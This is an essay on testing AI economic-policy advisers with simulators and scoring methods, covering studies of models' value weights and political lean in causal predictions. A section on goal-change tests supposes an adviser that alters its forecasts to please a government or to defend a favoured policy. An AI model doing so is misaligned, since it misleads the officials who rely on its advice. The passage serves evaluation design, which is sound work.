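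| Cut in interest rate (points) | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The adviser sees the starting figures but not the equations. The best rate cut is three points because the government weights its two goals equally. It would be four points if unemployment counted double, and two if unemployment counted half. With equal weights, a two-point cut achieves 4 of the possible 4.5 points of improvement. After the adviser chooses, the simulator adds the next quarter's shocks and reports the new figures, and the adviser chooses again.

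*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a test of this kind for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024. In each of four rounds, the model is given the state of the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed. It then picks a policy lever and how much to change it, within set limits. The loss is the sum of weighted squared misses over the next eight periods. The model can give reasons, but they don't count toward the score, so good writing cannot raise it as it might with a human marker.

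Before testing the model, Dubey and colleagues tried a few hand-picked actions with a short scoring horizon. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Of the five actions they list, only one lowered the loss, and by less than 1 percent. An adviser trained on this short-horizon score would learn to do nothing, even though cutting rates is the standard response to a recession. They attribute the higher losses to the short horizon, which includes the costs of acting but not the benefits that arrive several quarters later. That is plausible, but they have no results yet for longer horizons.

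### Three ways to build an economy

Central banks use equation-based simulators, such as the Federal Reserve's FRB/US, the European Central Bank's NAWM II and the Bank of England's COMPASS. Many such simulators are DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, in which households and firms plan ahead, random shocks hit the economy and prices adjust to balance supply and demand. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes the three central-bank simulators as approximations for normal times. They leave out spirals in which falling property values reduce lending and output, which lowers property values further. A government would have to worry about such a spiral if automation put millions of people out of work and many stopped paying their mortgages, but testing an adviser in these simulators would not show how well it handles one.

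Other simulators have language models play the people. The simulated economy in *SimCity* (2025) reproduced the well-known links between low unemployment and high inflation and between output and unemployment. This is encouraging, but a simulated economy can show the right correlations even if its people would respond to a new policy differently from real people.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, tested how simulated residents respond to cash payments. They had 100 agents, all running on Qwen3.8-27B, work, shop and run businesses in a simulated tourist town in Nepal, and gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. After thirteen simulated days, the agents had spent 3 to 4 percent of the money, while estimates for human households run from 20 to 50 percent. Studies of people usually cover months, which may explain part of the gap.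 Little of the extra money from tourism reached workers, either. When tourist arrivals were twelve times as high, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages hardly differed. An adviser who recommended cash payments to revive spending would score badly in this town, mainly because its residents hoard money. Replacing Qwen with another model, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome the study measured.

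Better artificial households may be possible. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests 13 models on 32 prediction tasks drawn from six American household surveys, including some on responses to policy. Training a small model on survey data and averaging several of its predictions cut the numerical error by 24 percent and beat the strongest general-purpose model. However, such data do not exist for untried policies.

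A third kind of simulator learns how the economy moves from data instead of hand-written equations. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained several of these on data from DSGE models and measured their errors against those models' results. The learned simulators did well in normal conditions, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large under very large shocks. Adding training data on rare shocks and different policy rules roughly halved the errors under large shocks for the more flexible simulators. It also cut the errors under new policy rules by a factor of 10 to 280 where the new rule led to conditions unlike those in the original training data. The Lucas critique applies again here, because a simulator trained under only one policy has little basis for predicting the effects of another. Since both the extra data and the correct answers came from DSGE models, the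 results show that the extra data helps learned simulators imitate DSGE models, but not whether it helps them predict a real economy.

### When the simulator also marks the advice

An adviser can try out several policies in a simulator before recommending one. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built for this purpose. Its households are neural networks trained on American survey data, and equations determine how their decisions affect wages, prices and output. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then set taxes or pension rules to raise GDP, either choosing them directly or first testing candidate policies in the simulator. The researchers ran each version five times, with and without an epidemic.

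| Policy | Gain in total reward from planning, no epidemic (%) | Gain in total reward from planning, epidemic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Pensions | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With planning, the model mostly chose lower and less progressive income taxes. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.9 percent higher than under the model's direct choices, or 10.3 percent higher when the simulation included the epidemic.

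The same simulator helped choose the policies and then scored them, so some gain was almost inevitable. Even if a simulator's scores had nothing to do with the real economy, an adviser who tried five policies in it and picked the best would outscore one who picked at random by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The experiment shows that DeepSeek's model can use a planning tool, which is a useful skill, but it does not show that the model's tax advice would raise GDP in America.

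The rise in GDP also depends mainly on people working more hours, which is one of the simulator's weaker predictions. Total hours were 13 percent higher without the epidemic. When Mi and colleagues checked the artificial households against survey data from 2020 to 2024, the typical error in predicted changes in hours was 94 percent of the error from predicting the average change for everyone. The simulator also has too few people out of work, with 7 percent working no hours, compared with 24 percent who reported working none in the survey data. That is a serious flaw for testing advice on an automation shock, where the main question may be how many people stop working.

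*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play both the adviser, a tax planner, and 100 workers with different jobs and political views. The planner set tax rates for the seven American income brackets, the workers chose their hours, and the government shared the revenue equally. After each tax year, the planner saw how welfare had changed and adjusted the rates. Its final rates raised welfare by 93 percent compared with actual US rates, while a benchmark named after the economist Emmanuel Saez, who developed a formula for optimal tax rates, raised it by 114 percent.

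Coming this close to the benchmark is only limited evidence that the planner's tax schedule is near the best possible. The researchers could not apply Saez's formula to the seven brackets, so they searched for better rates by varying the schedule in the same simulator. They describe the benchmark as a variation on the planner's solution, and a search that starts there can easily miss a much better but quite different schedule.

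The 93 percent gain is also hard to interpret. A worker's welfare depended on income, hours and whether Llama, playing that worker, rated the taxes as satisfactory. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that taxes one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes would halve that worker's welfare. A worker who became satisfied could therefore double their score without earning more. If Llama misrepresents what entrepreneurs or teachers want, it will make the same mistake as planner and as worker, and the error will not show up in the score.

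### How one assumption can change the answer

The advice that scores best in a simulator can also depend on a single assumption. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. Each of the 25 firms starts with eight positions and hires the cheapest adequate applicant. A person finds an opening only occasionally, whereas each AI system applies to five firms every period. All participants follow fixed rules, without language models, and wages never change. The table compares each case with the same market without AI.

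| Cost of AI (% of human wage) | Rise in unemployment (points) | People dismissed per run | Positions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80 | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90 | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

Unemployment rises more when AI is expensive. A firm replaces a worker if the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing, which is two periods' wages. If AI costs 70 percent of the wage, it saves 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 periods' wages, so firms replace workers. At 90 percent it saves only 1.2, so firms dismiss nobody. But cheap AI also makes expansion profitable, and people get some of the new jobs. When AI costs as much as a person, firms grow less, and AI systems still fill many of the openings because they apply for so many. Even when Fofanah limited each AI system to one application per period, unemployment rose by 8.5 points at equal cost.

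Suppose an adviser recommends a tax that raises the cost of AI from 70 to 100 percent of the human wage. In this simulator, the tax would more than double the rise in unemployment, before counting any use of the revenue. A ban on dismissals would cut the number of people who lose out on work from 12.2 to 5.0 when AI is cheap, but it would have no effect when AI costs as much as human labor, because firms are not dismissing anyone in that case.

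The result also depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to a lower price. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent. In the simulator, a firm's *n*th position brings in

1.2 × (8/*n*)^(1/*ε*)

times the human wage, where *ε* is the elasticity. When a firm has doubled in size, its sixteenth position brings in 0.76 wages if *ε* is 1.5, which is too little to pay a person but enough to pay for cheap AI. If *ε* is 8, the position brings in 1.10 wages and can support a person. With AI at 70 percent of the wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 4.1 at 2, by 0.7 at 4 and by 0.3 at 8. If firms cannot add or remove positions at all, it rises by 23.7 points.

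Fofanah presents these numbers as illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts of real markets. Flexible wages, for example, might let people keep more of the jobs at lower pay. But a tester who used any one of these versions as an answer key would also be deciding how much danger the adviser should find.

Assumptions can favour a policy less visibly. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, simulated 1,000 Chinese workers and found that education subsidies for people on low incomes partly reduced the inequality caused by AI. Language models make the workers' decisions, but fixed rules determine many of the results. Workers who stay in a job highly exposed to AI lose 25 percent of their wage, and those who successfully retrain gain 21 percent. Because the simulator does not model demand for labour, the raise is the same whether ten people retrain or all of them do.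 In a real economy, a large retraining programme could increase the supply of the new skills enough to lower wages for them, which is one of the main reasons to doubt the policy.

### Scoring across rival simulators

A high score may thus show only that an adviser is good at running one artificial economy. Economists had the same problem earlier with interest-rate rules. Levin, Wieland and Williams's *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* compared rules in four economic models and found that complicated rules tuned to one model typically did badly in the others.

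*Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) compares three economic models that differ more widely. In the first, people base their decisions entirely on what they expect to happen. In the second, everything depends on the past, and the third combines the two. A rule that builds up interest-rate changes over a long time works well in the first model, because people react at once to the rates they expect later. The same rule makes the economy unstable in the second model, because nobody looks ahead.

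They then looked for the rules with the lowest average loss across all three, and for those with the lowest worst-case loss. Rules that smoothed interest rates moderately did well everywhere, provided that the loss function gave real weight to both output and inflation. When the loss function counted only inflation, no simple rule did well in all three. Whether robust advice exists can therefore depend on the government's goals. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes a survey that describes one robust policy as "suboptimal in each model, but highly costly in none", which would be a reasonable standard for an AI adviser too.

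The same approach can separate the simulator that trains an adviser from those that score it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an interest-rate rule that Hinterlang and Tänzer trained in a simulator learned from American data from 1987 to 2007. The rule cut the loss by more than 35 percent compared with common rules. It also kept inflation and output steadier than those rules did in eleven other economic models, which is much better evidence. Dubey and colleagues plan a similar test for a language model, training it in some of their six simulators and testing it in others. So far their paper gives only the hypothesis that training in several simulators will help, and the results for held-out simulators are blank.

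Averaging the scores across simulators can hide a disastrous result in one of them, so Dubey and colleagues intend to report each simulator separately, along with the worst case. The worst case can also mislead, as these invented losses show.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 2 | 4 | 30 | 12.0 | 30 |
| Adviser B | 6 | 9 | 29 | 14.7 | 29 |
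| Best possible policy | 2 | 3 | 28 | | |

Adviser B has the better worst-case score because it does one point better in an economy where no policy works well, although it is clearly worse in the other two economies. Scoring by regret avoids this problem by favoring A, whose largest regret is 2, compared with 6 for B.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing interest-rate paths under a range of economic assumptions. Scoring by loss made the least relevant assumption in the range the worst case in 98 percent of draws, while scoring by regret put the worst case inside the range in 75 percent. A tester who uses worst-case loss may therefore be ranking advisers by their performance in the least believable simulator.

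Rival simulators can also contain the same mistake. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* describes a public archive of more than 150 economic models in a common format, so an adviser can easily be tested in dozens of them. But Fofanah knows of no earlier model of job search in which AI systems compete with people for work. If the archived models all omit this competition, their agreement about a policy is little evidence of how it would work in an automation shock. It would be more useful to test the adviser in a few simulators that differ on disputed points, such as how much demand grows when prices fall, whether wages adjust and whether people who lose their jobs keep looking for work.

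Simulators will sometimes differ even on the direction of an effect. Mi and colleagues compared theirs with Mark Gertler's established economic model. When the government borrowed heavily at first, output rose by 0.1 percent in their simulator and fell by 0.5 percent in Gertler's model. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which is right. Testers can at least reject simulators that fail on policies with known effects. They could give the simulated households a cash grant, as Regmi and colleagues did, or offer displaced workers wage insurance and check whether employment rises about as much as it did in the American programme. A simulator could pass both checks and still be wrong about a national basic income, which no country has tried during a large automation shock.

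## Separating value judgments from errors about cause and effect

A simulator scores advice with a loss function that the tester chose, so an adviser can score badly for two reasons. It may have misjudged what a policy would do, or it may have judged the effects correctly but applied different priorities. People tend to call both problems political bias, but only the first is an error, which better evidence can correct. The second is a mismatch with the government's goals, and a government that knows about it can tell the adviser to use the government's priorities instead.

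### One recommendation, two causes

Economists disagree about how many workers would lose their jobs if a rise in the minimum wage gave one million others better pay. If employers already pay as much as the work is worth to them, a higher minimum makes them hire less. If they have been able to keep wages below that level, or if better pay makes vacancies easier to fill, employment may not fall.

In this invented example, the best evidence suggests that the increase would eliminate 50,000 jobs. The government considers one lost job as bad as 30 raises are good, so it counts those losses as equal to 1.5 million raises. Because the increase would produce only one million raises, the government should reject it. Three advisers look at the same proposal.

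| | Forecast of jobs lost | Raises that make up for one lost job | Losses, counted in raises | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence, government's values | 50,000 | 30 | 1,500,000 | Reject |
| Adviser A | 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 | Adopt |
| Adviser B | 20,000 | 30 | 600,000 | Adopt |
| Adviser C | 80,000 | 15 | 1,200,000 | Reject |

Advisers A and B both recommend the minimum wage increase. A has the facts right but values a job less than the government does, while B shares the government's values but underestimates the job losses. Neither showing A more research nor reminding B of the government's goals would help.

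Adviser C gives the recommendation the government should want, but only because its exaggerated forecast offsets the low value it puts on a job. A tester who graded only the recommendations would pass C and fail the other two advisers. C would then give the wrong recommendation on the next question where its two faults pushed in the same direction.

### Recovering an adviser's trade-offs

A tester can ask an adviser how it weighs unemployment against inflation, but the weights it states may differ from the ones its choices imply. To measure the implied weights, the tester can describe two countries without mentioning any policies and ask which is doing better. For example, country A has 7 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation, country B has 5 percent of each, and the two are otherwise the same. The adviser doesn't have to forecast anything, so its beliefs about what policies do can't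 affect its answer.

The tester then varies inflation in country B and repeats each question many times. If the adviser chooses each country half the time when B's inflation is 5 percent, it would accept three more points of inflation to avoid two points of unemployment, or 1.5 points of inflation for each point of unemployment.

With many different pairs, the tester can fit a formula to all the choices at once. Give each outcome a value

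*V* = −(*α* × *u* + *β* × *π*),

where *u* is unemployment, *π* is inflation, and *α* and *β* are the adviser's unknown weights. The probability that the adviser chooses A over B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*V*ᴮ − *V*ᴬ)).

A computer finds the weights that best fit the choices. The implied exchange rate is *α*/*β*, the number of points of inflation the adviser would accept to lower unemployment by one point. If *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.6, the rate is 1.5. With these weights, the adviser would choose country B about 65 percent of the time if inflation there were 4 percent. Doubling both weights would make the choices more consistent without changing the exchange rate.

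The exchange rate may also change with the state of the economy. Under the loss function from the simulated example, (*π* − 2)² + *w* × (*u* − 4)², it is

*w* × (*u* − 4) / (*π* − 2).

With *w* = 1, a point of unemployment is worth three points of inflation when unemployment is 7 percent and inflation is 3 percent, but only a third of a point when both are 5 percent. A second pair of countries can show which formula fits an adviser's answers better. Country C has 9 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation, and country D has 7 percent unemployment and higher inflation. An adviser with a fixed rate of 1.5 would prefer D as long as its inflation was below 5 percent. An adviser using the loss function, with *w* chosen to match the first answer, would accept inflation up to about 6.2 percent. Tests of advice on automation shocks should therefore include pairs with very high unemployment, because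 weights measured when unemployment is near 5 percent may not apply there.

### The weights behind AI advice

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured such weights with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to separate their effects. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played a minister or central bank governor deciding on one of five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate change, freer trade, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Staff projections described seven outcomes, each in a high or a low version, making 128 combinations per policy and 640 in all. The model rated each combination 100 times, on a scale from 0 for "definitely reject" to 100 for "definitely adopt".

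The table shows how much the rating changed, in points, when an outcome was high instead of low.

| | All five policies | Interest-rate decision only |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 | −17.5 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 | −15.9 |
| Income inequality | −14.3 | −14.0 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 | −18.1 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −9.6 |
| Inflation | −7.1 | −12.9 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 | −0.5 |

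The model took some account of its role. As a central bank governor, it gave inflation more than twice as much weight as it did for any other policy, but still less weight than unemployment. That would be a mismatch at the European Central Bank, whose main legal duty is to keep prices stable, but less clearly one at the Federal Reserve, which must also pursue high employment.

Chupilkin put the stimulus question to four more models and found that unemployment had the largest effect on all five models' ratings, though the weights varied a great deal. High unemployment lowered the rating about twice as much as high inflation did for Gemini 2.0 Flash, three times as much for GPT-4o mini, five times for GPT-4o, seven times for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 17 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose reaction to inflation was too small to distinguish from zero. A finance ministry could get different advice from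 two of these models even if both predicted exactly the same effects from a policy. Fiscal stimulus is also largely meant to reduce unemployment, so any adviser might rate a package much lower if unemployment would still be high afterwards.

The ranking depends on how far apart the high and low versions are. Inflation was either near 2 percent or at 5 percent, a gap of three points. Growth improved in both versions, by either 0.5 or 2 points, a gap of only 1.5. Per percentage point, the model's rating moved by about 2.4 for inflation and 2.0 for growth, so growth mattered much more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests.

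These figures come from the first version of the study, published in July 2025. In the December revision, Chupilkin reports that most models strongly preferred high growth as well as low unemployment and low inequality. Low inflation and low public debt still mattered less, and the models still strongly favoured low unemployment and low inequality in monetary policy decisions. Chupilkin also found signs of loss aversion, a stronger reaction to a deterioration than to an equally large improvement, which a single exchange rate would not capture.

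Chupilkin calls the pattern left of centre. The label is debatable, since voters of most parties dislike unemployment, and the first version compares the models only with each other. Showing whether the models' priorities are to the left of voters' or ministers' would require answers from those groups. The prompts also didn't include the government's goals, so the experiment measured the models' default priorities. A minister who asks for advice without stating goals will get advice based on those defaults.

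### Testing beliefs about cause and effect

Testing whether models misjudge effects in a political direction requires questions with known answers. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from EconCausal, a benchmark of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a treatment, such as a minimum wage increase, an outcome, such as employment, the direction of the effect and a paragraph of background. The model is given everything except the direction, which it has to predict. Its values should not affect its prediction of whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no statistically significant effect or had mixed effects.

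The researchers looked for cases where people who favour government intervention and people who favour markets would expect different results. They asked four models, a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok, what each side would expect, without showing them the published result. They took a majority vote for each side and kept the cases where the two votes differed. This left 1,056 contested cases, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications and accepted 94 and 98 percent of them. The professors saw the models' classification before judging each case, which makes agreement more likely.

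In 878 of the contested cases, the published finding matched one side's expectation, the interventionist side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. The researchers tested 20 models on these cases. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's errors that fitted the interventionist view minus the share that fitted the market view.

| | Accuracy, interventionist findings (%) | Accuracy, market findings (%) | Gap (points) | Lean of errors (%) |
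|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 70.3 | 59.8 | +10.5 | +4 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the finding fitted the interventionist view. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and the two newest Claude models. All 20 did worse on contested cases than on the rest of the benchmark, by about 13 points on average. The gap between the two sides varied by subject, from 20.2 points in health care to 1.0 in trade. It was 14.7 points in welfare and redistribution, which includes many of the policies that governments would consider in an automation shock, such as a basic income.

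The gap changed little across five versions of the prompt, staying between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing the models an example of a related finding did not reliably remove it. Part of the gap seems to come from the text that models learn from, because two Qwen models already had gaps of 10 and 11.5 points before their developer trained them to follow instructions. That training made them more accurate but widened the gaps to 20 and 16 points.

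### How much of the gap is bias

The market findings may have been harder to predict. To check this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each case from 1 to 5, then matched interventionist and market findings on the same subject with the same rating. This left 352 cases on each side. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still had a gap. GPT-5-mini had the correct answers when it rated the cases, so if it is itself biased toward intervention, it may have rated market findings as harder because they went against that bias. Matching on its ratings could then understate the gap.

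Difficulty matching leaves another explanation open. Since 57.7 percent of the findings supported the interventionist side, a model that has learned this will do better on that side even if it leans no further than the journals do. Take a model that knows the answer in 35 percent of cases and guesses in the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy is

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.577 ≈ 0.725 on interventionist findings, and

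0.35 + 0.65 × 0.423 ≈ 0.625 on market findings.

That is a gap of 10 points, almost exactly the study's average, yet the model would make about 139 errors in each direction. Matching would not close the gap, because a model that answers one question at a time gets no sign that the tester has balanced the set. Lee and colleagues report that the models' answers closely tracked the published record. When a model gave one side's answer, it gave the interventionist one 59.5 percent of the time on average, less than two points above the interventionist share of the findings.

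The direction of a model's errors on the full set is therefore better evidence of bias than its gap in accuracy. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 10 points, but of its roughly 263 errors, only about two more fitted the interventionist view than the market view. Qwen3-8B made about 49 more interventionist errors than market ones, which suggests a lean. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 27 more market errors than interventionist ones. Fifteen of the 20 models leaned toward intervention by this measure, mostly by less than their gaps suggest. The newest models in the study leaned less toward intervention than older ones or leaned toward the market, so the result may not hold for their successors.

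The gap matters to a government even where it comes from guessing, because most of these models are less likely to be right about a proposed policy when the truth fits the market view.

### Published findings as a standard

All these measures treat the published findings as correct. Each finding has passed peer review, but researchers choose which questions to study, and journals choose which results to print. If studies that find a benefit from government programmes are easier to publish, the benchmark will reward models that lean toward intervention. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. When they adjusted for whether a finding was positive, negative, null or mixed, the models' advantage on interventionist findings shrank by about a tenth, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 50 percent higher for those findings. This adjustment can't correct for unpublished studies.

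The benchmark also marks only the direction of an effect. In the minimum wage example, Adviser B forecast 20,000 lost jobs when the evidence supported a figure of 50,000. B would get full marks for predicting a fall in employment but would still give the government the wrong recommendation. "No statistically significant effect" can mean either that a policy does nothing or that the study was too small to tell. Each finding also concerns one place and time. Evidence that a modest rise in the minimum wage caused no job losses in one region is little help in predicting the effect of doubling it nationwide while machines are getting cheaper.

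As in a backtest, a correct answer may also come from memory, and Lee and colleagues name this as the next thing to investigate.

### Why another study found a market lean

*Silicon Experts* found that most models matched the votes of market-oriented economists slightly more often than those of interventionist ones. This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, who compared models with published results instead. Individual economists' votes on policy questions mix beliefs about effects with values. If economists as a group are more or less favourable to intervention than the published results are, a model could lean one way relative to the votes and the other way relative to the results.

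The two studies' results for individual models are closer than their headline findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the market side in both. GPT-5.2 matched the two groups of economists equally often in *Silicon Experts*, and its errors in the study by Lee and colleagues were almost evenly balanced. Chupilkin's experiment, by contrast, supplied the effects of each policy and measured only the weights that models gave them. A model could put a high weight on unemployment, predict correctly that a minimum wage increase would reduce employment, and recommend against it. Readers might call that model left-wing if they saw only its weights, or right-wing if they saw only its recommendation.

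### Changing only the goals

A goal-change test examines values and causal beliefs together. The tester gives the adviser the same scenario, data and policies twice, changing only the government's stated goals. Each time, the adviser forecasts the effects of every policy and recommends one. The forecasts should stay the same, while the recommendation should follow the goals.

The test works only if a different policy is best for each goal. In this invented example, an adviser forecasts that a job guarantee would raise employment by 3 points and cut poverty by 1 point, and that cash payments would lower employment by 1 point and cut poverty by 4. If a point of poverty counts *r* times as much as a point of employment, the job guarantee scores 3 + *r* and the cash payments score −1 + 4*r*. The scores are equal when *r* is 4/3. Given these forecasts, the adviser should recommend the job guarantee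 to a government that counts the two goals equally, and cash payments to one that counts poverty double.

| Recommendation | Forecasts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stay the same | The adviser applies the government's goals |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | The adviser ignores the stated goals |
| Changes | Change | The adviser adjusts its facts to suit the government |
| Stays the same | Change | The adviser adjusts its facts to defend a favourite policy |

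An adviser that adjusts its facts to suit the government may do the most harm, because its memos will look persuasive. A minister who wants more people in work would read that a job guarantee is highly effective, while a minister who cares mainly about poverty would read that the same policy hardly works.

Repeated runs show whether forecasts changed with the goal or only varied by chance. For example, the adviser might predict that a job guarantee would raise employment by an average of 3.0 points in 20 runs with one goal and 2.1 points in 20 runs with the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each set. The difference of 0.9 points is nearly five times its standard error of 0.19, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

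The tester can also give the adviser a series of values for *r* and see where the recommendation switches. Suppose the adviser's own forecasts imply that it should stop recommending the job guarantee once poverty counts more than 4/3 as much as employment. If it doesn't switch until the government says that poverty counts three times as much, it is probably still applying some of its own weights. The test would therefore show whether stating goals is enough to override defaults such as those Chupilkin measured.

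A change of goals can change a policy's effects. If a central bank announces that it now cares less about inflation, people will expect prices to rise faster, and the same interest-rate cut will cause more inflation. A government that is keen on a job guarantee may also run it better. The scenario should therefore say that the goals are confidential and that officials would carry out each policy in the same way under either set of goals. An adviser that makes the same mistake about the minimum wage under both sets of goals would still pass, so evaluators also need a test that checks the forecasts against evidence.

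### Stating the criteria openly

Professional policy analysts face the same problem, and they can reduce it by publishing their criteria. The DeepMind Institute, a venture of Google DeepMind, did this for policies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies by their effects on people's agency and democratic power, their effects on welfare and resilience, how well they would work across different scenarios, and their feasibility.

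Scoring policies on separate criteria lets readers see where they disagree. Whether a policy would hold up in several scenarios is mostly a question of cause and effect, while the importance of agency relative to welfare is a value judgment. If one policy scores 8 for agency and 5 for welfare, and another scores 5 and 9, the second wins 14 to 13 with equal weights. If agency counts double, the first wins 21 to 19. A government can change the weights without disputing any of the scores.

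Both authors work for Google DeepMind, which develops AI and has a financial interest in how governments tax and regulate it. Open criteria don't remove this conflict of interest, because choosing the criteria is a judgment and the scores may also be biased. But they let someone with different interests score the same policies and compare the results.

A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, automates the assessment with a multi-agent method. It evaluates 24 policies on work, welfare and tax, for disruptions ranging from mild to the end of most human labour. It favours a phased "least regret" strategy built on a negative income tax. Under this tax, the state pays people whose income is below a threshold and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the agents are language models, how they weigh the criteria by default could influence the result even when the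 criteria are public. Repeating the assessment with different stated goals would show whether the ranking of the policies changes, and whether the agents' estimates of each policy's effects also change.

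## Detecting repetition of popular but flawed ideas

An adviser with no political lean can still misjudge a policy. The errors that Lee and colleagues counted favoured one political side or the other, but some mistaken ideas about automation appeal to people of every party. These ideas appear many times in a language model's training text, and the model may repeat them where they don't apply.

The fault is applying a framework because it is common in the adviser's training text, even where its assumptions fail. A framework is a general account of how part of the economy works, which people use to make predictions and give advice. One example is the idea that workers who lose their jobs to machines need new skills to move into new jobs, which assumes that those jobs exist.

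If a scenario describes thousands of vacancies that require the skills taught in retraining, an adviser that recommends retraining is agreeing with a well-supported consensus, and the idea's popularity doesn't count against it. If machines also do the new jobs in the scenario, recommending retraining for the same reason is a mistake. An adviser that expects mass joblessness when most economists don't may be right or wrong, and it shouldn't gain or lose points for holding a minority view.

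### Is familiarity the cause?

The hardest part of the definition to establish is the "because". An adviser might also recommend retraining by mistake because it misread a table.

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 policies whose effects published studies had measured. Some of these effects were surprising. For example, when day-care centres began to fine parents for arriving late, more parents arrived late. The familiar idea that fines deter people was wrong in this case, and the models were right about the effect only 39 percent of the time, although the experiment is one of the most cited in behavioural economics. Across all the cases, the number of times a study had been cited did not predict the models' accuracy.

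This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that models repeat whatever is common in their training text, because citations measure how familiar a model is likely to be with a study, not with the popular idea. The idea that fines deter people is far more common than any study of day-care centres, and nobody measured how common it was.

When the models had to predict the direction of an effect, they were right on 69 percent of the surprising findings and 68 percent of the obvious ones, so popular intuitions can't account for most of their mistakes. When the prompt told them to reason step by step, however, accuracy rose by 27 points on the obvious findings but only 14 on the surprising ones. Only eight of the surprising findings were in this format, and GPT-5.2 got them right 94.5 percent of the time, so not all models share the weakness.

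The popularity of a view had a clearer effect when it was stated in the prompt. When the prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had done nothing, accuracy on the same eight findings fell from 70 to 42 percent. A minister who mentions a supposed consensus when asking for advice may therefore receive the same view in the answer.

### Three claims about automation

Long-run employment data contradict the idea, common among people who fear machines, that an economy has a fixed amount of work and every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. About 86 million Americans had jobs in 1975, and nearly twice as many did fifty years later, although output per hour had more than doubled.

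Over a year or two, or within one line of work, the claim can be nearly true. A tax office has a fixed number of returns to process, so software that halves the time per return halves the hours. The claim can also be roughly right for a whole economy if wages can't fall. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy in which employers find it hard to cut pay. In the model, AI lowers the demand for labour at first, even when it makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and unemployment can follow.

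Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour fallacy", and that phrase has itself become popular. An adviser that uses it to dismiss every warning about job losses is also repeating a popular but flawed idea, because a warning may be based on rigid wages or weak demand rather than on that belief.

Optimists tend to say that technology always creates enough new jobs. Their best evidence is the long-run record, including the young women who became typists when machines took over the telephone switchboards. The claim holds if new tasks appear about as fast as old ones disappear, and if people can do them more cheaply or better than machines. Neither condition is guaranteed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by David Autor and colleagues finding that machines have displaced workers faster since about the 1980s, and that new kinds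 of work have sometimes appeared too slowly to make up for it.

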